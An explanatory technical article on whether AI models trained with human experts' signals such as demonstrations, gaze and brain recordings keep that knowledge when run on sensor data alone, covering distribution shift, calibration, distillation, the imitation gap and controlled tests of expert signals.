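# Running a trained AI system on sensor data alone: whether it keeps what human experts taught it

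## What it means to run without the human

Many AI systems learn from people and then work without them. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs come close to the desired ones. People supply demonstrations, labels, corrections and sometimes recordings of their gaze or brain activity, all of which are human-derived signals. After deployment, when the model works on real inputs, it reads cameras, instruments or records. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that this method is attractive because experts can often show what to do even when they could not program it. The paper's early example is ALVINN, a small neural network from 1988 that learned to turn camera images into driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America.

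Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a driving simulator and used their reactions to help train a program that brakes and accelerates a simulated car. Once trained, the controller runs without anyone wearing electrodes. Its only input is frames from a forward-facing camera, simplified to show what kind of object each pixel belongs to.

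The controller may start to drive badly because the streets look different from the ones in training or because traffic rules have changed. If it keeps adjusting itself as it drives, it may have overwritten what it learned. It may also never have learned anything from the drivers' reactions. These faults look much the same to someone watching the car, but they need different repairs.

### Inputs, supervision and later help

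"Without the human" can mean that the inputs include no human signal, that no person supervises the run, or that no person supplies labels or updates afterwards. A system can lack one of these kinds of human involvement and still have the others.

The camera-only controller takes no human signal as input. Zhuang and colleagues note that earlier systems that learned from brain signals often needed a person to wear electrodes while they ran. In the new design, the brain recordings are privileged information, which means they are available to the model only during training.

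A system that runs on sensor data alone may still have a person supervising it. The FDA, the US medical regulator, publishes a glossary that places AI products on a spectrum from assistive to autonomous. A wearable monitor that alerts a clinician to abnormal vital signs is assistive. A product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist is autonomous. Both can run on sensor data alone, but only the monitor's output goes through a person before it affects the patient. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the international group of device regulators IMDRF, describes that person as able to override or reverse a recommendation and to intervene in or interrupt the automation.

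A supervisor who has this power may not use it, and can be in the room yet contribute very little. The same draft lists automation bias (relying on the machine over one's own knowledge), verification fatigue and the gradual loss of clinical skill among the risks, and warns that such problems may develop too slowly for testing to catch.

A system that runs without people may still get help from them later. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) observe in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that labels, the right answers for recorded cases, are often unavailable while a system operates. Labels may still arrive later, and so may new versions of the model. In the United States, manufacturers can update a device's AI software under a plan that the regulator has reviewed in advance, without a new application for each change the plan covers, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in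 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. So an X-ray product might run with no radiologist present and still receive a new version every year, built on radiologists' fresh labels. A test car, by contrast, may carry a safety driver who sometimes takes the wheel, while nobody records the corrections or trains on them, so the car is supervised during the run but gets no help from people afterward.

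### Frozen models and adapting models

Whether a model can lose what people taught it depends on whether its parameters change in operation. The model's output for an input *x* is *f*(*x*; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters. In a frozen model, θ stays the same throughout operation. The FDA calls such a model "locked", meaning that it gives the same output every time for the same input and does not change with use. Given a camera frame saved on launch day, a frozen controller will brake exactly as hard as it did then.

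A frozen model therefore keeps whatever the experts' signals put into θ. It can still become less accurate if the inputs change or if the correct answers for the same inputs change.

In an adapting model the parameters change over time, so θ becomes θ<sub>t</sub>. The frame from launch day may now produce a different output, which isn't necessarily better. The FDA glossary describes continual learning as taking in new data "while retaining prior knowledge", which is better read as an aim than a guarantee. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes catastrophic forgetting, in which an update on new patients makes the model worse at what it handled before. Future patients who resemble the old cases then get worse predictions too. Performance is likely to fall on rare conditions and particular groups of patients, among others.

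Engineers who retrain a model can check it before they release it. But a model can also update itself from unlabelled inputs as they arrive (test-time adaptation), and a bad change can then take effect before anyone has looked at it. IMDRF calls it critical to verify that updates are safe before putting them into use. That is easy to arrange for a yearly release and much harder for a model that changes by the minute.

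Some products fall between the two. According to the same draft, a device that contains a third party's general-purpose model can perform worse when that model changes. A hospital could believe it owns a frozen system while a supplier replaces the model inside it.

### Representations and how they drift

A neural network turns its input into a series of intermediate descriptions called representations, which are lists of numbers. Each layer makes the description slightly more abstract, so early layers respond to edges and later ones to whole objects. The last stage of the network computes its answer from these representations. Representation drift is a change in them over time.

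The network's internal representation can be written as *h* = *g*(*x*; θ), where *x* is the sensor input and θ is the network's parameters. If θ is fixed, *h* can change only because *x* does. When snow covers the lane markings, for example, *h* moves into ranges that were rare in training, then returns to its old values when the snow melts. If θ itself changes, the same road in the same light produces a different *h*, and the old values don't return when the snow melts. Adapting the early layers but not the last stage creates a further danger, because the last stage was trained on the representation those layers used to produce.

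Neither kind of drift is harmful in itself, because a model can represent a snowy road quite differently from a dry one and still brake at the right moment.

### When the world changes

Let *x* be an input and *y* the right answer for it. The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) · *p*(*x*)

Either factor can change: *p*(*x*), which is how often each input occurs, or *p*(*y*|*x*), which is how likely each answer is given the input.

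Covariate shift is a change in *p*(*x*) while *p*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shopping habits that change with the seasons while fraudsters' strategies do not. Concept shift is a change in *p*(*y*|*x*). Guan and colleagues give the example of doctors adopting new clinical guidelines, after which a patient with the same test results may get a different diagnosis. Many writers say "data drift" where others say "covariate shift".

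Covariate shift doesn't change the correct output for any given input, so in principle it should not harm a model that has learned *p*(*y*|*x*) correctly for all possible inputs. Real models learn it well only where their training data were plentiful, and the shift can expose weaknesses that have been there since training. For example, a model trained on elderly patients has had little relevant data for younger ones, even if the same diagnostic logic applies to both.

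Concept shift is worse, because even a model that had learned everything its experts knew would now be wrong. It is also harder to fix because, as *Shift Happens* (2021) notes, the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way, and more unlabelled camera frames or patient records will not usually reveal the new relation.

### Ranking cases and getting the risk right

Many deployed models output probabilities, which can misstate the risk or rank cases in the wrong order. Suppose a model rates 100 cases at 80% risk. If 80 turn out positive, the model is well calibrated at that level, because its predicted probability matches the observed frequency. If only 65 do, it overstates the risk by 15 percentage points. It may still rank cases well, since those 100 could all be at higher risk than the cases it rated at 40%.

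The ability to rank cases is called discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the ratings, not their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this limitation with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

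A change in how common a disease is can have a similar effect on an untouched model. Guan and colleagues imagine a sepsis model built in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used in one where 20% do. If septic patients look the same in both hospitals, and so do patients without sepsis, then by Bayes' theorem every patient's odds of sepsis are higher in the second hospital by the same factor, (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. A patient whom the model rates at 50% has a risk of about 69%, and one rated at 20% has a risk of about 36%. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so a model can keep its AUROC for years while its probabilities become less accurate, as kidney-injury models did over nine years in one study that the same review describes.

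Researchers use several numbers to express calibration:

- **Expected calibration error** is the typical gap between predicted and observed. Sort the cases into groups by predicted risk, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed share of positives in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the 100 cases above come with 300 others rated at 10%, of which 30 turn out positive, the error is (100/400) × 0.15 + (300/400) × 0 = 0.0375. The result depends on how one draws the groups, and it does not tell whether the predictions were too high or too low.
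- **Calibration intercept** shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Its target is 0. A negative value means that the model overstates risk and a positive one that it understates it. Statisticians work it out on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For the 100 cases alone, with 80% predicted and 65% observed, it is about −0.77.
- **Calibration slope** shows whether predictions are too spread out. Its target is 1. Below 1, high risks come out too high and low risks too low; above 1, everything huddles too close to the average.

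In a test on 894 women, ADNEX ranked tumours well by risk of malignancy (AUROC 0.91) and spread its probabilities about right (calibration slope 0.93). But its probabilities were too low overall (calibration intercept 0.81), and 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted.

Errors of this kind change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart disease risk that rank patients almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

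### Knowledge that was never there

The model may not have the experts' knowledge on launch day, although we have assumed so far that it does. Expert knowledge here means the measurable gain in a model's behaviour from training on experts' signals, and that gain can be small or zero, however impressive the experts were.

What experts taught a system can be lost at many points. Recordings of experts include movements that nobody should copy, as Osa and colleagues warn, and someone has to separate these from the skill. A model may also learn an expert's path without the judgement behind it. Zhuang and colleagues cite driving models that imitate experts' routes but cut turns incorrectly to reach a target point. Their own system uses a network to predict drivers' brain responses from images. The network was right 82% of the time on data split about evenly between strong and weak responses, and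 they say it is specific to the scenarios it trained on, so some of what the drivers' brains registered probably never reached the controller.

A model can also have statistical faults from the start. An overfitted model, which has learned the noise in its training data along with the pattern, predicts risks that are too extreme as soon as it is used on new cases, so its calibration slope falls below 1. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish this from causes in the setting, such as a different mix of patients. Someone who first measures the slope in the third year of operation and finds 0.7 cannot tell from that number whether the model has drifted or was always like this. To find out, they would need a measurement on new cases from around the time of launch.

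Knowledge can thus be lost, outdated or never acquired, and each problem needs a different remedy. Only models whose parameters change can lose knowledge in the strict sense, and restoring a saved copy of the old parameters can reverse the loss. IMDRF wants device makers to plan for such rollbacks. Guan and colleagues call outdated knowledge staleness. Restoring old parameters doesn't fix it, because those parameters are themselves outdated. The model needs information about the new right answers, from people or from recorded outcomes. If the controller never learned what it should have from the drivers' reactions, no earlier version has that knowledge, and the controller has to be trained again.

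## How expert signals are built into a model that will run on sensors alone

Engineers can build experts' signals into a model in at least four ways. They can train it to copy the experts' actions, steer its attention towards where the experts looked, have it imitate a second model that receives more information, or reward it based on a prediction of how a person would react.

### Copying the expert's actions

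The simplest method is behaviour cloning. People perform the task while a computer records what the sensors showed at each moment (*x*) and what the person did (*a*). An algorithm then looks for the parameters θ that make the average error as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>; θ))

Here *n* is the number of recorded moments, *i* indexes them, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the person's action. For the pressure on a brake pedal, ℓ can be the squared difference between the two. For a choice among a few actions, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the person took.

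For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of this kind for robot arms. Twenty people each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations. The tasks included opening a rice cooker and putting a syringe on a tray. The participants steered the arms remotely while watching the robot's camera pictures on a screen. The model takes in pictures from several cameras, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs the next 50 movement commands. At run time it gets the same three inputs and works without an operator.

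A low loss on recordings of an expert doesn't prove that the model uses the right cues. Suppose the recordings of a driver include the dashboard light that comes on when she brakes. A model could fit them well by braking whenever the light is on, and then never brake once it drives alone. Researchers call this causal confusion, and it is one reason to record where people look as well as what they do.

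### Guiding attention with gaze

An eye tracker recorded the gaze of Pani and colleagues' operators 300 times a second as they worked. The team turned these recordings into a training signal as follows:

1. The operator sees one camera view at a time, but the model sees several. Software uses depth measurements and the cameras' positions to work out where the same point lies in the other views, and then corrects the result by matching visual details. This worked for 71% of the points in the right wrist camera and 79% in the left one. Where it fails, the software assumes that the operator looked at the centre of the image.
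2. The software spreads each gaze point into a soft blob and adds up how much of it falls on each of the small patches into which the model divides an image. The result, *G*, gives every patch a share of the operator's gaze, and the shares sum to 1.
3. The model has a similar set of shares, *S*, called its attention. They determine how much each patch contributes when the model relates the image to the instruction.
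4. Training minimises the usual action loss plus a penalty for the mismatch: *L* = *L*<sub>action</sub> + λ · *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*G* ‖ *S*).

The term *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*G* ‖ *S*) = Σ *G*<sub>j</sub> ln(*G*<sub>j</sub>/*S*<sub>j</sub>), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares match. If 80% of the operator's gaze falls on the rice cooker's button but only 20% of the model's attention does, the penalty is 0.83. If the model's share rises to 70%, the penalty falls to 0.03. λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to getting the action right. Of the values the team tried, 0.001 worked best, and average success on 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

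A method that uses gaze only in the training loss needs no gaze input when the robot runs. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) distinguishes methods that penalise misplaced attention from those that mask or crop the image around a predicted gaze point, and from those that train one network to predict both gaze and actions. Cropping, by contrast, requires a gaze predictor that keeps running after deployment, and a wrong prediction may remove part of the scene the controller needs. *GABRIL* (2025) applies its gaze penalty to the network's internal representation. It also needs no gaze at run time, and contrasts this with two earlier methods that do need it.

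A gaze predictor can also supply training data. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), researchers recorded where people looked as they watched videos of simulated robots, tuned a predictor on the recordings, and used the predictor's heatmaps to train the robot's model. This way, a modest set of recordings can provide gaze data for far more footage, but the robot's model learns from predicted human gaze, including any errors in the predictions.

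### Distilling a teacher that sees more

Experts often leave written notes or test results that will not exist for new cases. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, give the example of a biopsy. The image is *x*, the oncologist's report on it is *x*\*, and the label *y* says whether the tissue is cancerous. A deployed model would get only the image, so the report is privileged information. One could train a model to guess the report from the image and then classify both, but guessing a whole report is probably harder than telling cancerous tissue from healthy. They propose a procedure called generalized distillation instead:

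1. Train a model called the teacher, *f*<sub>t</sub>, to predict the labels from the reports.
2. Use the teacher to compute a set of probabilities for each training case, known as soft labels: *s*<sub>i</sub> = σ(*f*<sub>t</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>\*)/*T*).
3. Train another model, the student, on the images, with both the true labels and the soft labels as targets.

The student *f*<sub>s</sub> is the function *f* that minimises

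(1/*n*) Σ [(1 − λ) · ℓ(*y*<sub>i</sub>, σ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>))) + λ · ℓ(*s*<sub>i</sub>, σ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)))]

In this formula *n* is the number of training cases and *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the student's list of scores for case *i*, one per class. The softmax function σ turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy between a target and the student's probabilities. The imitation parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the student learns only from the true labels, and at 1 it learns only from the teacher's soft labels. The temperature *T* is a positive number that controls how evenly the soft labels spread probability across the classes.

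Suppose the teacher scores a biopsy 4 for "cancerous" and 0 for "healthy". With *T* = 1 the soft label is 98% cancerous, and with *T* = 4 it is 73%. If the true label is "cancerous" and λ is 0.5, the loss for this case is smallest when the student predicts 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 73%, or about 87%. For a doubtful biopsy with a soft label of only 52%, the loss is smallest at 76%. Both biopsies have the same true label, so the student can learn only from the soft labels that the oncologist's report made the second diagnosis look less certain.

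Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that this can greatly reduce the number of training examples the student needs. In statistical learning theory, error after *n* examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* on difficult problems and 1/*n* on easy ones, so a thousand examples of an easy problem can reduce error as much as a million of a difficult one. They assume that the teacher's problem is easy because the reports are so informative about the diagnosis, and that soft labels let the student learn faster than plain labels would. If both assumptions hold, the teacher helps most when examples are scarce. If the reports contain little information about the diagnosis, or the student cannot reproduce what the teacher does, the argument gives no reason to expect a gain.

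A teacher also makes mistakes, and a fixed λ gives them the same weight as its good answers. *A Generalized Meta-loss function for regression and classification using privileged information* (Asif, Dawood and Minhas, 2018) replaces λ with a separate weight for each case, exp(−*T* · the teacher's loss on that case). With *T* = 1, a teacher loss of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.90, and a loss of 3 gives a weight of 0.05, so in the second case the student learns almost entirely from the true label. The method can also predict quantities, such as how strongly two proteins bind. In that example, the teacher uses the proteins' three-dimensional structure, and the student uses only their amino-acid sequences, which are much easier to obtain.

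Self-driving research uses the same idea with actions in place of diagnoses. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes Learning by Cheating, a method in which a teacher with access to the true state of the simulated world trains a student that receives only images. The teacher is often a program. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) explain that human driving data are costly to collect in simulation, so researchers use programs that read positions and speeds directly from the simulator. Some of these programs follow hand-written rules, and others are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to increase its reward. The human knowledge in a rule-based teacher is whatever its programmers wrote into the rules.

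### Rewarding a controller with predicted brain responses

People can also influence reinforcement learning through the reward, which is how Zhuang and colleagues used drivers' brain activity. They recruited 32 people but excluded 12 who felt sick in the virtual-reality headset or did not engage enough with the driving. The other 20 each wore 64 electrodes and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In the main task, they followed a car that braked without warning every 4 to 7 seconds, while a car close behind discouraged them from hanging back.

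An unexpected event produces a peak in the brain's electrical activity, called the P3, about 300 to 500 milliseconds later. The drivers' peaks were clearly higher when they had to brake themselves than when a computer worked the pedals and they only steered. Drivers whose peaks came later tended to brake later, though the evidence for this link is weak (*p* = 0.044).

The researchers counted a response as strong if it exceeded 1.7 microvolts. The network that predicts strong responses from images averaged 82% accuracy over five rounds of testing on data held back from training, with results between 77% and 86%. A standard image network, ResNet-18, was about as accurate (81%) but ran at roughly a third of the speed, which matters because the reinforcement learner uses the predictor repeatedly during training.

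The prediction enters the reward at each time step *t*:

*r*<sub>t</sub> = −*p*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) − 100 (if the car collides) + ω · *r*<sub>idle</sub> + δ · *r*<sub>gap</sub>

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the last three camera frames and *p*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) is the predicted probability of a strong brain response. The term *r*<sub>idle</sub> is −1 when the car is almost standing still, *r*<sub>gap</sub> rewards a good following distance, and ω and δ are weights. A collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in the most alarming situations. The minus sign before *p* is there because Zhuang and colleagues interpret a strong response as a sign of mental load or difficulty, so they train the controller to avoid situations that would provoke one.

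After training, only the camera-based controller remains. The team tested it in simulated towns where it had not trained, on the braking task and on left turns through traffic that does not give way. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each collision, so the maximum is 100. The table gives the average over five training runs, with the spread after the ± sign.

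| Training method | Human signal | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from predicted brain responses | Brain activity of 20 drivers | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |
| Reward from ranked preferences | 2,000 comparisons of short clips by three people | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Behaviour cloning as a starting point | Driving demonstrations | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Human guidance mixed into the learner's experience | Human driving actions | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
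| Reinforcement learning with a collision constraint | None | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | None | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |

The brain-based reward has the highest average in both tasks, but the spreads are wide and overlap. If the spreads are standard deviations, its 13-point lead over ranked preferences in emergency braking is only about 0.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. Its 63-point lead over plain reinforcement learning in that task is nearly four standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. In left turns, its lead over plain reinforcement learning is 12 points, or about 1.2 standard errors. Both controllers that learned from human driving did worse on left turns than plain reinforcement learning, which used no human signal.

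None of the competing controllers had a similar alarm signal built without brain data, so we can't tell from the scores whether the drivers' reactions mattered or whether any sensible measure of danger would have helped as much. There are only two scenarios, and the response predictor is specific to them. The simulator supplied the simplified camera images that the controller uses to drive. A real car would need another model to produce these images, and that model would make mistakes.

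### When the expert acts on information the sensors don't carry

Even perfect training cannot teach a student to use information that it never receives. Suppose the expert acts on the sensor input *x* and also on something else, *z*, such as a siren that the camera cannot pick up. The student sees only *x*. If it is flexible enough and learns to match the expert's choices from unlimited recordings, it ends up with

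π(*a*|*x*) = E[π<sub>expert</sub>(*a*|*x*, *z*) | *x*]

The left side is the probability that the student takes action *a* given *x*. The right side is the expert's probability of taking that action, averaged over the values of *z* that occurred with *x* in training and weighted by how often each did. Weihs, Jain and colleagues prove this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) and call the resulting difference between expert and student the imitation gap.

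Suppose 100 moments look identical to the camera. The expert hears a siren and brakes in 30 of them, and drives on in the other 70. A student model that sees only the camera images and gives braking a probability *q* has an average cross-entropy loss of −0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*). The minimum loss is 0.61, at *q* = 0.3, and neither more data nor a larger network can lower it.

If the student brakes at random with a probability of 30%, it brakes on average 30 times in 100, as the expert does, but only 9 of those are for the 30 sirens and the other 21 are when there is no siren. If it always takes the likelier action, it never brakes and misses all 30 sirens. If it controls the pressure on the pedal and learns by squared error, it presses the brake to 30% every time, which the expert never did.

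A camera-only driver might do better than any of these. Suppose a driver loses 10 points for missing a siren and 1 for braking needlessly. Over 100 moments, the student that picks at random loses about 231 points and the one that never brakes loses 300, while one that always brakes would lose only 70. The expert could hear, so she had no reason to drive that cautiously, and the recordings contain no example of it.

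The 30% also depends on the roads where the recordings were made. If the car moves to a district with a fire station and sirens become twice as common, braking should be the right response to the same camera picture 60% of the time. This is a concept shift for the student, even though the expert's rule, brake when you hear a siren, has not changed.

Weihs and colleagues show how badly imitation can fail with a game called "poisoned doors", in which an agent chooses among *N* doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a secret code, which is the same in every game. The others need no code. One of them, chosen at random each game, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A student that imitates the expert without this knowledge learns to choose at random among the doors that need no code, for an expected reward of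 −2(*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1), or −0.67 with four doors. The student would do best to learn the code and take the reward of 1, but the expert never demonstrates this. Further training by trial and error may not fix this, because the student would first have to unlearn its habit and then find a long code by luck.

A reward model has a related weakness. The image-based predictor of Zhuang and colleagues can learn only the average brain response to each scene, so it averages out the effects of anything else that influenced the drivers, such as a sound. But a controller that learns from rewards does not have to reproduce an average action. It can search for the actions that work best with its own sensors, including cautious ones that no expert took.

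### Ways to narrow the gap

Sometimes the missing information is in the sensor data but spread over time. If a pedestrian walked behind a parked van three seconds ago, the current frame doesn't show her but an earlier one does. Niu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation*, work this out for a simple simulated machine in which a measured quantity changes at the rate *a* · *x*<sub>2</sub> + *d*. The expert controller receives the gain *a* and the disturbance *d*, but the student doesn't. A single reading gives one equation with two unknowns. If the rate is 3 when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 and 3.5 when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 2, then *a* must be 0.5 and *d* must be 2.5, provided neither changed between the readings.

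The team trained a network to use recent readings to estimate only the gain, and left the rest of the calculation to a fixed formula. In eight simulated one-minute trials, this network's tracking error was 0.0080, compared with 0.0072 for the expert and 0.0259 for a conventional controller. Networks that copied the expert's actions directly failed in every trial, even when they received the history of readings. History can help only if the hidden conditions leave traces in the measurements; a longer video without sound, for example, would still not reveal a siren.

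Another option is to take information away from the expert. Nguyen and colleagues changed a rule-based driving expert so that it ignored road users outside the student's camera view and traffic lights the camera could not show. They also made it drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, when the student's sensors are less reliable. The same student model, trained on the same amount of data from the modified expert, raised its driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres. The expert's own score remained 73, so the student did not improve because the expert drove better. On much shorter routes, the student gained only about one point.

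It is still unknown whether this carries over to human experts, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The obvious equivalent is to show people only what the sensors show. The operators in the robot-arm recordings worked this way. They watched the robot's camera pictures and could choose only among its own views. But drivers in a real car have wide vision, hearing and a sense of motion, all of which will affect their recordings.

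Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, automate the adjustment. They train the teacher and student together, with a penalty in the teacher's reward for actions the student cannot reproduce. In one test, the teacher could distinguish a safe path through a maze from deadly lava, but the student could not. A teacher trained without the penalty took the path, and its students failed to follow. With the penalty, the teacher learned to go around the whole maze, and its students copied it.

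In a harder test, a simulated drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were, but the student had only a camera with a limited view. The penalty taught the teacher to point the camera in the direction of flight. With the penalty, students succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 38% without it and 5% with plain behaviour cloning. The teachers succeeded in more than 98%. The method also needs a teacher that an algorithm can retrain, so it can't work from a fixed archive of human demonstrations.

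ADVISOR, the remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, leaves the teacher alone and decides in each situation whether the student should imitate it. The loss for a situation *s* is

*w*(*s*) · (imitation loss) + (1 − *w*(*s*)) · (reinforcement learning loss)

To set *w*, the method trains an additional output of the network purely by imitation and measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The weight is *w*(*s*) = exp(−α · *d*), where *d* is that distance and α is a constant. In the siren example, the additional output gives braking a probability of 0.3. When the teacher brakes, *d* is −ln 0.3, or 1.2. With α = 4, the weight is then less than 0.01, so the student learns almost entirely from rewards. Where the additional output gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.99, the weight is 0.96 and the student imitates the teacher.

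On the poisoned doors, ADVISOR reached the best possible reward of 1, while pure imitation got −0.59 and pure reinforcement learning got 0. On a more realistic task, where a virtual robot has to reach a given point in a building, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. It did worse than reinforcement learning alone when the robot had to find a particular kind of object, succeeding 29.9% of the time compared with 31.6%. ADVISOR also needs a reward and a place where the student can safely make mistakes. Weihs and colleagues tested it mainly on navigation, where a program can quickly compute the expert's route.

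Often no one can write down a suitable reward. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people. The people can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot has no sense of touch. When it is unsure, it should turn the fruit around to inspect the other side, which the people never needed to do.

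The method first infers from the demonstrations which outcomes the expert values. It then adds the designers' estimate of the penalty for gathering information. Finally, it computes the policy that does best on average given what the agent doesn't know. In one example, there are two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 points and the other a tiger that loses the agent 100. An expert who knows where the gold is opens that door. An imitator without that knowledge opens a door at random and averages −45 points. An agent that gives up one point to listen for the tiger, and always hears correctly, gets 9.

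The method found the listening policy without observing a reward, but it depends heavily on the designers' estimate. If they assume listening has no drawback, the agent listens forever, and if they overestimate the drawback, it opens a door without enough information. The designers also have to specify which exploratory actions are allowed. In the experiments, Vuorio and colleagues gave the algorithm an exact way to infer the hidden condition from its observations. A fruit-picking robot would have to learn how to make that inference.

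## Tests of whether the expert's signal made a difference

A model trained with radiologists' eye movements can outperform one trained without them for reasons unrelated to the radiologists. Adding the signal usually also means adding training, a loss term or copies of the data, and any of these can improve a model by itself.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with a baseline: the same network, trained on the same cases and labels, without the human signal. It also needs a control, which is a model that gets a meaningless signal of the same form. If experts' gaze decides which parts of an image to hide, the control trains on images with equally large parts hidden at random. The gain then splits into two parts:

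score(expert) − score(none) = [score(expert) − score(meaningless)] + [score(meaningless) − score(none)]

The first bracket on the right is the effect of the content of the experts' signal. The second is the effect of the procedure, which would be there even if the experts had ignored the task.

Both models also need enough training. If the researchers stop early, a signal that only speeds up learning will look like added knowledge. The test should include data from other hospitals, with no retraining, because a model can learn quirks of one hospital's machines and patients that raise its score only there.

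Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind in *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning*. They further trained MedCLIP, an existing model for chest X-rays, on about 3,000 recordings of radiologists' gaze. The model learned to predict the representation of the next image patch a radiologist looked at, given the patches viewed before it. In the control, the patches came in random order. They then tested the models on three outside datasets without further training. The scores are AUROC, in points out of 100.

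| Outside dataset | MedCLIP, no gaze | Random order | Radiologists' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 56.6 | 52.3 | 58.1 |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 58.1 | 51.6 | 62.8 |
| SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax | 56.2 | 55.1 | 64.3 |

The radiologists' order clearly matters, since it beats random order by 6 to 11 points. But random order also made the model worse than it was before the extra training. On CheXpert, the radiologists' order raised the starting model's score by only 1.5 points, while random order lowered it by 4.4, which together make up the 5.9-point gap. Comparing the radiologists' order only with random order would therefore overstate its benefit about fourfold.

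### Eight readers and 80 chest X-rays

Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, trained 910 models to find out how much radiologists' gaze adds and how many radiologists it takes. Five radiologists and three residents each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months while an eye tracker recorded them. The X-rays covered four grades of lung disease, from normal to severe, with 20 in each. Training went as follows:

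1. Software turns each reading into a mask. Every point where the reader's eyes rested becomes a soft disc, larger for longer looks and wider pupils, and everything outside the discs goes black. When readers worked without AI assistance, one reader's mask kept about 21% of the image.
2. A network that has already learned from everyday photographs trains on the masked X-rays, and all its parameters can change.
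3. The team freezes everything except the last stage and trains a new last stage on the 80 whole X-rays. From then on, the network receives whole images and no gaze.

The baseline skips the first two steps. It keeps the network as it was after training on photographs and trains only the last stage on the 80 whole X-rays.

The team repeated this with seven network designs, ten random starts and 13 training conditions: no gaze, each reader alone, and four panels of readers. They tested the models on X-rays from 1,366 other patients of the same health system, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Other readers had graded these X-rays. The main score is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four grades, where 100 is perfect. The F1 score for a grade combines the share of that grade's cases the model finds with the share of the model's assignments to that grade that are right.

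The table's first row gives the baseline's scores. In the rows below, the macro F1 and AUROC columns give the change from the baseline in points, averaged over all network designs. The calibration column gives the error itself rather than the change. The last two columns come from datasets collected elsewhere.

| Gaze used in training | Masked images | Macro F1 | Calibration error | AUROC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUROC, MIMIC-Eye |
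|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.15 | 0.142 | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| One reader (average) | 680–720 | +1.87 | 0.116 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.85 | 0.080 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.39 | 0.069 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | 3,541 | +5.33 | 0.078 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | 5,685 | +7.47 | 0.073 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

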